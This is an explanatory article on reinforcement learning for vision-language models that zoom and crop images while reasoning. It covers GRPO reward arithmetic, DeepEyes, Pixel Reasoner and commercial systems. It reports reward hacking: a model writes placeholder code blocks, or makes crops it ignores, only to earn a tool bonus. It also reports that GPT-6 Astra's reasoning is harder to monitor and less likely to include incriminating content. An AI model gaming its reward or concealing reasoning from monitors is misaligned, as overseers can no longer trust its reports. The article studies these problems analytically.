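# Reinforcement learning for models that zoom, crop and draw while they reason

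## How a model is trained to manipulate images while it reasons

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Usually, the model encodes an image once and then reasons only in words. In a newer approach called "thinking with images", the model can request edits partway through its reasoning, such as a crop, a zoom, a rotation or a drawn line, and then continue with the resulting image in its context. OpenAI's o3 made this approach widely known in 2025. Research groups soon began to train smaller, open models to do the same by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's complete attempts at a question and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each attempt leaves intermediate images that a person or a program can inspect afterwards. These images might make the reasoning checkable, or they might only look like evidence, depending a good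 deal on what the training rewards.

### One question, step by step

"What is the color of the cart?" is a question that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, use as an example. Suppose it comes with a street photograph 2,246 pixels wide and 1,582 high, in which the cart is green and about 60 pixels across. One complete attempt at the question, known as a rollout, might go like this:

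1. The model writes some text: there seems to be a cart right of centre, but it is too small to judge, so a closer view would help.
2. It writes a tool call with four coordinates, [1540, 870, 1740, 1070].
3. A program outside the model cuts that rectangle out of the photograph and adds the crop to the model's context.
4. The model writes a second passage, which describes a cart with a green body.
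5. It writes its answer: green.

The crop in step 3 is the returned image, the only part of the rollout that the model does not write. In *DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025), one of the first open systems of this kind, a call consists of the tool's name, the top-left and bottom-right corners of a box, and an optional label for the object inside. The format does not ensure that the label matches the pixels, so a call with the label "the cart" can return a picture of a lamp post.

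The model may also answer straight away, or zoom several times up to some limit (six zooms in the training of DeepEyes, eight turns in that of Zhao and colleagues). Zhao and colleagues write the general case as a sequence:

$$\tau = (z_1, v_1, z_2, v_2, \ldots, z_K, v_K, z_{K+1}, \hat{y})$$

Each $z$ is a stretch of the model's text, including any tool call, and each $v$ is an image the tool returns. The answer is $\hat{y}$, and $K$ is the number of zooms. The cart rollout is $(z_1, v_1, z_2, \hat{y})$. When $K = 0$, the model answers directly and the rollout is $(z_1, \hat{y})$.

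The survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (Su, Xia and colleagues, 2025) formalises older visual reasoning as predicting each word from the question, the words so far and one fixed set of image features. When a model manipulates images as it reasons, the new images join the context, and later words depend on them too. The original photograph also stays in the context, so when the model writes "green", it has both the photograph and the crop available, and the format doesn't show which one the answer came from.

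### What a single look loses

An image encoder turns a picture into a limited number of visual tokens, the units that the language part of the model reads alongside words. Older encoders produced very few. The one used in *V* (Wu and Xie, 2023) accepts 224 by 224 pixels and produces 256 tokens. The street photograph has to shrink about tenfold along each side to fit. The cart is then only 6 pixels across and fills less than a fifth of the 14-by-14-pixel patch that each token covers, so its colour will probably be lost. If the model instead encodes the 200-by-200 crop as a separate picture, all 256 tokens go to the crop, and about 23 of them cover the cart.

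Wu and Xie trained the same type of model on the same data with and without a search component that finds and crops the relevant objects. On their benchmark of small objects in large photographs, accuracy was 45.0% without the search and 75.4% with it. Random guessing scores 36.0%, and people score 99.0%.

Recent models allow far more tokens per picture, which changes what a crop is useful for. In the training runs of Zhao and colleagues, the whole picture could take up to 10,240 tokens, or about 8 megapixels. The street photograph has only 3.6 megapixels, so it goes in at full size, and a crop contains no pixel that the model did not already have. The crop does magnify the scene, though. Every crop got at least 256 tokens, so the cart goes from four or five tokens to about 23. An 8K photograph, at about 33 megapixels, must lose half its resolution along each side to fit the same limit, and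 a crop from the original file brings the lost pixels back. Zooming is therefore clearly useful on the largest pictures. On a picture that fits at full size, magnification may still help, but it is much less clear that the model needs the crop.

Zooming is also partly circular, because the model must choose the coordinates from the same coarse view in which the cart is hard to see. It has to detect that something is missing and predict where it is.

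Systems before reinforcement learning relied on prompts, fixed search procedures or imitation to manipulate images. ZoomEye searched a tree of sub-images and ViCrop chose regions using the model's own attention, both without training. Visual CoT fine-tuned models on 438,000 examples and CogCoM on 91,000, according to Su and colleagues. Wu and Xie's SEAL also learned from supervised examples, and it followed a fixed search routine that split the picture into smaller and smaller patches until it found the target.

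### The benchmarks

Most experiments on thinking with images measure accuracy on the same few test sets, nearly all of which focus on small targets in large pictures.

- V\* (also V\*Bench), from Wu and Xie, has 191 photographs averaging 2,246 by 1,582 pixels, with 115 questions about an attribute of an object, such as its colour or material, and 76 about the relative position of two objects.
- HR-Bench 8K asks about fine details in photographs of roughly 8K resolution.
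- HR-Bench 4K uses regions that its makers cropped from those 8K photographs around annotated objects, according to the description in *Revisiting Multimodal KV Cache Compression* (2025).
- VisualProbe is a set of visual-search problems that the makers of Mini-o3, a system trained for long searches, built to be hard.
- MME-RealWorld tests perception and reasoning on high-resolution real-world scenes, in an English and a Chinese version; a smaller edition has the suffix Lite.

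V\* is a small benchmark in which each question is worth about half a percentage point, so a two-point gap between two systems is a difference of about four questions.

### Which parts of the rollout get trained

A rollout mixes text from the model with images from a cropping program. Training adjusts the probability of only the model's own tokens, which make up its reasoning, the coordinates and its answer. The returned images stay in the context and influence the text that follows, but they are not training targets because the model did not produce them. Zheng and colleagues implement this with a token-level mask that removes the returned images from the training loss. Zhao and colleagues likewise apply the training signal only to generated tokens.

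This makes sense as engineering, but training never compares the sentence about the crop with the crop itself. It can only change where the model points and what it writes afterwards. If the second passage had described a red cart, the mask would not have detected or corrected the error, so any correction would have to come from the reward.

The image encoder can also learn, because the learning signal from the text can pass back through the network into it. Zhao and colleagues update their encoder during reinforcement learning. A model trained with a zoom tool can therefore also get better at interpreting the whole image before it zooms, and come to need the tool less.

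### Scoring one rollout against another

Both groups train with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, traces to the DeepSeekMath paper of 2024. The model attempts the same question several times (16 times in DeepEyes, 12 in Zhao and colleagues' runs). A program gives each rollout a reward $R_i$, and GRPO turns the rewards of a group of $G$ rollouts into advantages:

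$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A positive advantage means that the rollout did better than the group average, as *OR Else* (2026) explains, and a negative one means that it did worse. Training then makes the tokens of above-average rollouts more likely and those of below-average rollouts less likely, but limits how far a single update can go.

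Suppose the model attempts the cart question 16 times, earning 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. This gives a rare success a large weight. If 12 of the 16 are correct, each success gets about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. If all 16 are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

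*Learning to Use Tools* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, states that GRPO gives all tokens of a response the same advantage. So when the cart rollout ends in "green" and earns +1.73, the crop's coordinates and the sentence describing the crop both get +1.73, even if the box was in the wrong place or the sentence was false. Over thousands of rollouts, training can still favour good crops if they lead to correct answers more often than bad ones do. It doesn't favour them on questions that the model can answer from the whole photograph, because there good crops don't lead to correct answers more often.

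### What the reward pays for

The simplest scheme is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. It keeps data costs low because it needs only question-and-answer pairs, not hand-drawn boxes or written examples of reasoning. Most systems add a small format reward for output that a program can parse.

An outcome reward alone does not specifically encourage the model to zoom, so many systems add a tool bonus, an extra reward for calling a visual tool. Some give the bonus for any call, while DeepEyes gives it only when the answer is also correct. Under this condition, a rollout that zooms at random and gets the question wrong receives no bonus, but one with a pointless zoom and a correct answer still receives the full bonus.

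GRPO's arithmetic makes such a bonus stronger than it looks. Suppose all 16 rollouts are correct, 8 of them zoomed, and the bonus is 0.1. Rewards are then 1.1 and 1.0, the mean is 1.05 and the standard deviation 0.05, which gives the zooming rollouts an advantage of +1 and the others −1. With a bonus of 0.5 the advantages are again +1 and −1, because the division by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus. On easy questions, where correctness no longer tells the rollouts apart, even a very small bonus supplies the entire training signal, and what it teaches is to call the tool. (A variant of GRPO that skipped the division would not behave this way.)

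This is one opportunity for reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns the reward while defeating its purpose. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, argue that common reward designs reward a model for including crops whether or not they are correct, so it can insert arbitrary crops and work out the answer from its text. They expect this mostly early in training, when the model's visual reasoning is still weak compared with its textual reasoning. Zhao and colleagues attribute the problem to the training questions. When a question can be answered without zooming, a correct answer earns its reward even if the model ignored the crop, and the share of such questions grows as the model improves.

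The two explanations are compatible, but they call for different fixes. If the model zooms to collect the bonus, it is exploiting the reward, and the fix is a better reward. If it zooms habitually and is rewarded for a correct answer regardless of how it uses the crop, the fix is harder questions, and "hacking" is a poor description because the model isn't exploiting anything.

GRPO can only strengthen behaviour that already appears in some rollouts, and Zheng and colleagues found in early attempts that their base model tended not to zoom and often chose poor regions when it did. A common remedy is a cold start, a round of supervised training on example rollouts before reinforcement learning begins. Zhao and colleagues use 1,000 examples to teach the model the format of the tool call and how to reason about a returned crop. In some examples, they deliberately make the first zoom miss the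 target. The loss excludes the turn that requested the bad crop but includes the turns after it, so the model learns to recover from a miss without learning to make one. Zheng and colleagues filter the training data instead of using a cold start. Among their visual-search questions, they keep only those that can be solved by zooming into the annotated region.

### Four questions about a visual step

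This training produces rollouts that look like careful inspection, with a plan, a crop, a description and an answer. Determining whether the model really inspected the image at a given step requires answering four separate questions.

- Did the program carry out the operation that the log records?
- Is the crop relevant, that is, does it contain what the question is about?
- Is the reading truthful, in that the text after the crop agrees with what the crop shows?
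- Was there causal use, meaning that the content of the crop affected the answer?

The easiest question to settle is whether the program did what the log records. Anyone with the photograph and the four coordinates can crop the same rectangle and compare the results. But a match only shows that the program worked. If the model had written [1240, 870, 1440, 1070], the log would still be accurate, but the crop would show the street 300 pixels left of the intended spot, without the cart.

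Measuring a crop's relevance requires knowing where the cart is, so someone usually has to draw a box around it beforehand. Zhao and colleagues count a crop as showing the target if it covers at least 90% of the annotated box, and as missing it if it covers less than 10%. By that rule, the entire photograph would be a relevant crop. Zheng and colleagues track intersection over union, which is the area shared by the crop and the target box divided by the total area they cover. This penalises oversized crops, but also sensible ones. The 200-by-200 crop around the 60-by-60 cart covers the target completely and includes some useful surroundings, yet its intersection over union is only 0.09.

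A model can misread a relevant crop or truthfully describe an irrelevant one. Given a clear crop of the cart, it might write that no cart is visible, or wrongly call the cart red. If the crop shows only bare pavement, the model can write that the cart is not there and zoom again, which is about the best thing it could do.

Causal use is the hardest to detect, because a rollout can look flawless without it. When asked about the cart, DeepEyes wrote in its first passage that the cart was green, with a green body and green handles, and chose its answer option before calling the zoom tool. This order strongly suggests that the crop did not affect the answer, even if the crop was relevant and the description of it accurate. It does not prove it, since the model could still have changed its answer had the crop shown something else. Testing this requires changing the crop and checking whether the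 answer changes. Liu and colleagues do this by shifting and rescaling the box until it barely overlaps the original.

A crop can also influence the answer when it shows the wrong part of the image. Zheng and colleagues report a case where DeepEyes was asked about the colour of an awning. The model first guessed green and kept that guess after zooming in. On the second zoom, the box moved off the awning and onto something blue, and the model changed its answer and got the question wrong.

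Papers tend to call a model "faithful" when it passes one or two of these tests, but they differ on which ones. Zhao and colleagues use the word to mean truthful reading, where the text must be consistent with the zoomed image. They say explicitly that a model that zooms into the wrong region can still be faithful. Liu and colleagues require that the crops be causally relevant to the answer and contain enough information to derive the correct one. CodeV, another system that claims faithful visual reasoning, rewards the model for zooming into the right region, so its meaning is closest to relevance. The meaning of "relevance" also varies. Liu and colleagues use a second model, GPT-4o, to judge whether the crops support the answer that the model gave. The blue crop might well pass that test for the answer "blue", even though it doesn't show the awning.

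A model might choose the answer "green" from the whole photograph, then crop the cart and describe it correctly. This is faithful by Zhao and colleagues' definition, but unfaithful by Liu and colleagues' if the crop did not affect the answer.

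## OpenAI's o3 and later commercial systems: what outsiders can see

To test whether a crop affected an answer, researchers have to swap in a different crop partway through a rollout and let the model continue. They can do this with open models such as DeepEyes or Alibaba's Qwen3-VL because they run both the model and the cropping program. OpenAI runs both for its own models, so outsiders can study only what the product displays.

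### What OpenAI announced in April 2025

OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) introduced o3 and the smaller o4-mini, which can crop, zoom and rotate a user's picture within their chain of thought, the long internal reasoning that comes before the answer. They do this without passing the picture to a separate specialised model. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach them when and how to use tools, according to The Decoder's news report on the launch, *OpenAI’s new o3 and o4-mini models reason with images and tools*.

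OpenAI's announcement did not say what the reward was, so outsiders can't tell whether it included a bonus for using tools or depended only on the outcome. o3's behaviour doesn't show which. OpenAI acknowledges that the models sometimes make redundant tool calls and image edits, but either reward could produce those. It also says that the models can misread an image even when their tool calls have moved the reasoning in the right direction. With a zoom, this means cropping to a relevant area and then misreading it. OpenAI doesn't say how often either problem occurs.

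OpenAI reported 95.7% accuracy on V\* at a high reasoning-effort setting and called the benchmark largely solved. V\* has 191 questions, and 95.7% of 191 is 182.8, so the figure is presumably an average over several runs or over the two question types. OpenAI said it aimed to compare the new models with its older ones. These differ in more than the ability to crop, so an improvement could also come from better vision or longer reasoning.

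OpenAI has withdrawn both o3 and o4-mini from ChatGPT, the latter on 13 February 2026, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* (2026). Developers can still use them through the API, the interface that lets other software call the models, but OpenAI's *Deprecations* schedules o4-mini to shut down there on 23 October 2026 and o3 on 11 December. After that, most outsiders will have no way to reproduce the score.

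### The upside-down notebook

One of OpenAI's launch examples is a photograph of a notebook with the question "What is written on the notebook?" OpenAI's *图像思考* (2025), the Chinese edition of the announcement, reproduces what o3 displayed, in English. The model reasoned for 20 seconds, and the user saw roughly this:

1. Two steps appear with the label "Analyzed image".
2. In a short passage, the model plans to load the photograph, notices that the text is upside down and decides to rotate it.
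3. A third "Analyzed image" step appears.
4. In another passage, the model plans to load the photograph and zoom in, again finds that the text is upside down, and decides to rotate it. It then plans to crop the lower part and rotate the crop.
5. After a fourth "Analyzed image" step, the model answers: "4th February – finish roadmap."

The passages appear to describe the same discovery twice, which would be odd in a verbatim record but makes more sense if they summarize overlapping stretches of reasoning. The API works similarly. In *O3 / o4-mini unable to output files with Code Interpreter tool*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user's request to o4-mini includes a setting for a reasoning summary. A July 2025 copy of OpenAI's API reference also describes an encrypted version of the reasoning tokens, which a developer's program can send back on the next turn but can't read.

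This display helps answer at least two of the four questions about a visual step. A reader can check fairly easily by eye whether the program rotated and cropped the photograph. But the example shows no code or coordinates for these steps, so nobody can repeat them exactly, and the reader has to trust that the picture on the screen is the one that went back to the model. Relevance is also easy to judge, because anyone can see whether a picture contains the handwriting.

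It is hard for outsiders to establish whether the model's reading was truthful. They can compare the handwriting with the final answer, but they can't check the text that the model wrote right after looking at the picture. Neither displayed passage includes a transcription of the handwriting, and the summary would not show whether the raw reasoning first misread the date and then corrected it, or described something that wasn't in the crop.

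Outsiders can't tell whether o3's answer depended on the rotation. The rotation looks useful, because upside-down handwriting is hard to read, but o3 might have made out "finish roadmap" in the original photograph and rotated it only to confirm. The summary could look the same either way. In the cart example, the DeepEyes transcript at least showed that the model wrote "green" before it zoomed, but here outsiders can't see whether o3 guessed before or after it inspected the image.

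Outsiders can still run some experiments. A user could change the writing in the notebook and photograph it again, but this would change both the full image and every crop made from it, so a different answer would not show which image the model read. A developer could run many questions with and without the image tools, which would measure whether having the tools helps on average, but not whether a particular crop mattered.

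Token probabilities would allow a finer test, since they could show the probability the model assigned to "February" before and after the rotation, but ChatGPT did not display them. The API reference from July 2025 lists probabilities for the model's messages as a general option, but that option may not have applied to o3, and the messages do not include the hidden reasoning.

### A maze solved in code

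Another example from the announcement is much easier to check. A user gives o3 a 404-by-404-pixel picture of a maze and asks for a path in red. The model works for 1 minute and 44 seconds, and this time the display includes Python code and its printed output.

The model first converts the maze to greyscale and gets zero for every pixel, as if the picture were entirely black. It looks at the underlying data and finds black walls on a transparent background. From then on, its code treats transparent pixels as floor. It finds a gap 14 pixels wide in the top wall and another in the bottom wall, then runs a breadth-first search, which spreads outward from the start one pixel at a time until it reaches the exit. The code excludes the outermost ring of pixels, because otherwise the search could go around the outside of the maze. The search produces a path of 1,144 pixels, which the program paints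 red.

Anyone with the same picture can run this code and confirm that the path crosses no wall. There is also decent evidence that a tool's output influenced the model's next step, since the model switched from brightness to transparency after the tool returned zeros. But that output was printed numbers rather than an image.

The maze example is easier to check than the notebook example because a program computed the path, and the program's correctness doesn't depend on the model's own reasoning. In the notebook example, the tool only rotated and enlarged the picture, and the model read the handwriting in a step outsiders can't see. A visible crop is therefore weaker evidence than a visible calculation, even when both come from the same Python sandbox.

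### Gemini shows the code

Google added a similar ability to Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026. *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans, writes Python code that crops, rotates or annotates the picture, and receives the result in its context before answering. Doshi, a product manager at Google DeepMind, says Google trained the model to zoom in on fine details without an explicit request, but does not say what method or reward it used. At launch, the model still needed prompting for other operations, such as rotation. Google's *Agentic vision*, a guide to its Gemini Robotics ER models, describes the same use of Python for tasks such as reading instruments and inspecting circuit boards.

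According to Doshi, turning on code execution improves quality by 5–10% on most vision benchmarks. This is Google's own figure, but it isolates the tool's effect better than a comparison with older models would. The gain can't be attributed to cropping alone, because the same tool also lets the model count and calculate.

In one of Doshi's examples, the model counts the digits on a hand by drawing a box and a number over each one. Doshi says this ensures an answer based on "pixel-perfect understanding", which is too strong. The model places the boxes itself, so a finger it misses gets no box, and the drawing adds no new information about the hand. The drawing is useful to the person checking the answer, who can see what the model counted and would quickly notice a finger without a box.

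Gemini's API reveals more than o3's notebook example did. Google's developer guide, *Code execution*, lists the model's inline text, its code and the code's output as separate parts of the response. The sample program in the guide's Indonesian edition, *Eksekusi kode*, also displays the returned images. With the code and the original photograph, a developer can reproduce a crop exactly, determine whether the program did what the log records, and usually tell whether the crop was relevant.

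The other two questions remain difficult. A developer can compare the inline text with the crop, but Google counts reasoning tokens separately from the model's summary for billing, so the visible text may leave out much of the reasoning. Google also runs the code on its own servers, so the model has already used an image by the time the developer receives it, and the guide includes no method for substituting another.

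### GPT-6 Astra and Claude

OpenAI's newer models inspect images through Code Interpreter, a tool that runs Python in a sandbox. Developers have to add it to their API requests. OpenAI's guide *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* advises adding it for tasks where a person would zoom, crop or rotate. The current guide *Code Interpreter* lists image inspection with GPT-6 Astra as one use of the tool and says the code can also read individual pixels. According to the API reference from July 2025, developers could already request the output of such code.

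OpenAI publishes little about how it trains this behaviour. In the data and training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company says that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, but it does not mention image tools or any reward for using them.

Billed token counts offer some indirect evidence of what happens to the images. In *Huge escalation in input tokens when using code_interpreter*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports sending about 12 images to o3. The request used 8,953 input tokens without Code Interpreter and 129,487 with it, more than 14 times as many. According to a reply in the thread, each new image goes back in as input for further reasoning. If so, the model receives the edited images, which is necessary for them to affect its answer but doesn't show that they do.

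Anthropic's Claude models can also work with crops. *Section 6*, a set of third-party notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, records that Anthropic gave the model an image-cropping tool and a Python sandbox in its multimodal tests. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the commentator thezvi mentions a zoom tool that developers can provide so that Opus 4.5 can request an enlarged part of a computer screen. Outsiders can't tell from a model's ability to use such a tool whether it learned to do so through reinforcement learning, or what the reward was.

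Developers could, however, run a replacement test with a tool they provide themselves. If the developer's own program does the cropping, it can return the wrong part of the screen, and the developer can see whether the answer changes. Google says Gemini 3 models also accept custom tools alongside the built-in ones, so the same approach should work there. The developer would have to repeat each question many times because answers vary between attempts. The result would also apply to the model with a homemade tool, and the model might behave differently with the tool its maker supplies. Still, this seems to be the closest an outsider can get to testing causal use in a closed model.

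Even safety testers still have little access to the raw reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, could see the chain of thought of a near-final GPT-6 Astra for two days, but could not see that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI can read all of it, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's because Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. That finding does not mention images, and in the vision section of the system card, OpenAI tests only whether Astra responds safely to disallowed requests that combine text and pictures.

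## DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner: rewards for zooming

OpenAI and Google have not published the rewards behind their models' zooming, but two open projects from May 2025 published theirs. Zheng and colleagues built DeepEyes, the model that answered "green" before it looked at the cart. *Pixel Reasoner* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a second system, which can crop pictures and select frames from videos. Both groups started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open Alibaba model with about 7 billion parameters, and both found that the model stopped using its tools when they rewarded only correct answers.

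### Why the model stops zooming

Qwen2.5-VL-7B is bad at zooming before it is trained to do so. When Su and colleagues described their tools in the prompt, the model used them in 20.2% of its rollouts. Of those, 40.6% hit an execution error, 36.2% ended in a wrong answer and 23.2% in a right one, while text-only rollouts were right 49.5% of the time. Excluding execution errors, the tool-using rollouts were right about 39% of the time, which is still worse than text alone. The model may have used tools more often on hard questions, which would explain part of the gap. In *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum*, Helm and Gurevych (2026) found a much larger gap on V\*, where the same model scored 72.3% without a zoom tool and 15.7% with one. The lower score is far below random guessing, so many of the attempts with the tool probably ended without a usable answer.

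When rollouts that zoom are wrong more often than the others in their group, GRPO makes the tool call less likely. The model then zooms less, gets less practice and stays bad at it. Su and colleagues call this a "learning trap". They say a second cause is that many training questions don't require a tool, so the model loses little by giving it up.

After a cold start that taught it to use its tools, Su and colleagues' model used them in about 55% of rollouts. Under an outcome reward, that share fell to zero within 240 training steps. DeepEyes also stopped zooming when Zheng and colleagues removed its bonus. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports the same collapse, but accuracy improved while it happened, so the reward gave no indication of a problem.

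Models trained with an outcome reward don't always stop zooming, though. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) trained models from the same Qwen2.5-VL family with this kind of reward, and they kept making some useful zooms.

### DeepEyes pays for a zoom and a correct answer

The reward that Zheng and colleagues give each rollout can be written as:

$$R = f + c\,(a + b\,u)$$

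The format term $f$ penalises badly structured output. The factor $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $u$ is 1 if the model zoomed at least once. A correct answer earns $a$, plus the tool bonus $b$ if the model zoomed, while a wrong answer earns neither. The formula does not specify the sizes of $a$, $b$ and $f$. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses this reward as a baseline, sets $b$ to 1.

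Suppose a correct answer also earns 1 and the model attempts the cart question four times, with no format errors. The rewards are 2, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.75 and their standard deviation is about 0.83, which gives these advantages:

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zooms, answers "green" | 2 | +1.51 | +1 |
| Answers "green" directly | 1 | +0.30 | +1 |
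| Zooms, answers "red" | 0 | −0.90 | −1 |
| Answers "red" directly | 0 | −0.90 | −1 |

Without the bonus, training reinforces both correct rollouts equally, but with it, training reinforces the one that zoomed five times as strongly as the other. A correct direct answer even gets a negative advantage whenever its group contains more correct zooms than wrong answers, because the average reward is then above 1. Such groups become common as the model improves, and training starts to discourage correct answers that skip the tool.

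Now suppose the first rollout cropped [1240, 870, 1440, 1070], the stretch of street without the cart, and got the answer "green" from the whole photograph. Its reward is still 2 and its advantage +1.51, because the formula doesn't depend on what the crop shows. Training therefore reinforces those useless coordinates as much as it would have reinforced good ones.

The size of the bonus may help explain why DeepEyes could manage without a cold start. A bonus of 1 doubles the reward for a correct answer that uses zooming, so zooming gives a higher average reward if it is more than half as accurate as answering directly. The untrained model almost meets that condition in Su and colleagues' figures, where its accuracy is 23.2% with zooming, just under half the 49.5% it reaches with text alone. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different prompts and questions, but a bonus this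 large removes most of the reason to stop zooming.

### Training data and the three stages

DeepEyes was trained on about 47,000 questions: 22,000 visual-search questions about photographs, 14,000 about scientific charts and diagrams, and 11,000 that need arithmetic, common sense or other reasoning. In the implementation of DeepEyes in the training framework ms-swift, the model has the zoom tool for the photograph and chart questions but not for the reasoning questions, so it can't earn the bonus on those.

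Zheng and colleagues dropped questions that the untrained model always got right or always got wrong. They also removed wrongly labelled questions and rewrote multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones, which are harder to guess. They then kept a visual-search question only if the model could solve it by zooming into the annotated region. This filter shows that the right crop is sufficient but not that it is necessary, since a question that the model already answers correctly nine times out of ten from the whole picture could pass both this filter and the earlier one for difficulty.

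The filtering seems to have mattered at least as much as the bonus. The model scored 86.9% on V\* and 68.9% on HR-Bench 4K when trained on unfiltered data, compared with 91.6% and 74.1% when trained only on filtered visual-search questions. The latter version got worse at mathematics, so the final mixture also includes reasoning questions. Adding them left the V\* score at 91.6%, which fell to 90.1% only in the versions that also included chart questions.

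Training ran for 80 steps, each with 256 questions and 16 rollouts per question, or about 328,000 rollouts in total. Zheng and colleagues describe three stages:

- In steps 0–20, the model zooms more and more, but its boxes overlap poorly with the annotated targets.
- In steps 20–45, it zooms very often, and both the overlap and the accuracy rise.
- In steps 45–80, it zooms less and writes less, while overlap and accuracy stay high.

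The rising overlap shows that the crops became more relevant even though the reward does not score the box's location, presumably because good crops led to correct answers more often than bad ones did. Larger models also cropped more accurately, with an average intersection over union of 0.37 at 7 billion parameters and 0.53 at 32 billion.

In the last stage, the model seems to have learned to avoid repeat zooms, but not to judge whether a question needs a zoom at all. Zheng and colleagues interpret this stage as the model learning to zoom only when needed, but the bonus is the same for one zoom as for six, so it only encourages the model to zoom at least once. When Zhao and colleagues later tested the finished model, it still used the tool on more than 94% of questions.

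### What the bonus added

Zheng and colleagues trained several versions of the model to separate the effects of the tool and the bonus. Their accuracies, in percent, were:

| Version | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.2 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with text only | 88.5 | 75.4 | 60.8 |
| Zoom tool, no bonus | 87.4 | 53.4 | 55.4 |
| Zoom tool, bonus for any zoom | 87.4 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
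| Zoom tool, bonus only if correct | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 |

DeepEyes gained 18.9 points on V\*, but the text-only version gained 17.3 on the same data without zooming. The 1.6-point difference is about three questions. On HR-Bench 4K, the text-only version was slightly ahead, although Zheng and colleagues write that DeepEyes is better on all the benchmarks. The zoom tool clearly helps only on HR-Bench 8K, which has the largest pictures. DeepEyes leads there by 11.8 points.

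The no-bonus row is hard to trust as evidence for the bonus. Its score of 53.4% on HR-Bench 4K is 15 points below the untrained model's. A lack of zooming can't explain that, because the text-only version didn't zoom either and scored 75.4%, so something else probably went wrong in that run. The comparison between the two bonuses is more informative. Requiring a correct answer for the bonus raised scores by 2.7 points on V\*, 3.0 on HR-Bench 4K and 0.8 on HR-Bench 8K. With a bonus for any zoom, the model continued to zoom a minimal amount, but its zooming never developed further.

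Other groups have had mixed results with the same idea. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, the DeepEyes bonus quickly increased tool use but raised accuracy only modestly on a spatial reasoning test. *FaithEyes* (2026) reports that tool calls fell sharply towards zero even with a bonus for correct answers. Its explanation is that the model earns no bonus on questions it can't solve, however well it uses the tool, so nothing stops its code for those questions from getting worse.

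The clearest exploit comes from *DeepEyesV2* (2025), a follow-up in which the model writes Python code instead of choosing a box. Without a bonus, the model stopped writing code. With the DeepEyes bonus, it wrote working code at first, but ended up writing exactly one block per question, usually filled with placeholder comments. The paper calls this reward hacking. The term fits well because these comments have no use except to collect the bonus, whereas an irrelevant crop might be a failed attempt to find the right region.

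### Pixel Reasoner starts with examples

Su and colleagues chose a cold start instead. They trained the model on 7,500 example rollouts, 5,500 with tool use and 2,000 with only text reasoning, to expose it to both.

Su and colleagues first had GPT-4o write complete examples, but it sometimes cropped the wrong region and still answered correctly by reasoning in text. A model trained on such examples might learn to ignore its own crops, so they assembled the examples from a template instead. Each one contains, in order, GPT-4o's description of the whole picture, a stock sentence introducing the zoom, the annotated crop, and GPT-4o's analysis of that crop, which leads to the answer.

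They also built mistakes into 70% of the image examples. Some contain one or two crops that miss the target entirely, and others begin with a crop that is far too large. A correct crop follows in each case. The training loss excludes the bad calls, as in Zhao and colleagues' cold start.

### The curiosity reward

After the cold start, Su and colleagues train with GRPO on 15,000 questions, using eight rollouts per question. They want at least a minimum share of rollouts to use a tool, with few calls in each. For a question $x$ and a rollout $y$, the reward is:

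$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + \alpha \max(H - \text{RaPR}(x),\, 0)\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{PR}}(y) + \beta \min(N - n_{\text{vo}}(y),\, 0)$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. $\text{RaPR}(x)$ is the share of rollouts on question $x$ that use a visual tool, and $\mathbf{1}_{\text{PR}}(y)$ is 1 if rollout $y$ uses one and 0 otherwise. The target share $H$ is 0.3, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. If only one of the eight rollouts uses a tool, it receives a bonus of 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.125) = 0.0875. If two do, each receives 0.025. If three or more do, the share is above the target and the bonus is zero.

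The last term discourages repeated calls. $n_{\text{vo}}$ is the number of calls, $N$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.05, so each call after the first lowers the reward by 0.05. This is a soft cap, because a second call still raises the expected reward if it improves the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points.

Pixel Reasoner's bonus goes to wrong answers too, unlike the DeepEyes bonus. It is also much smaller, too small to offset the 26-point drop in accuracy when an untrained model uses a tool. Consistent with this, tool use fell from around 20% of rollouts to zero when Su and colleagues skipped the cold start. But even a small bonus has a large effect when all eight rollouts are right or all eight are wrong. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a lone tool-using rollout then gets an advantage of +2.65, whatever the size of the bonus.

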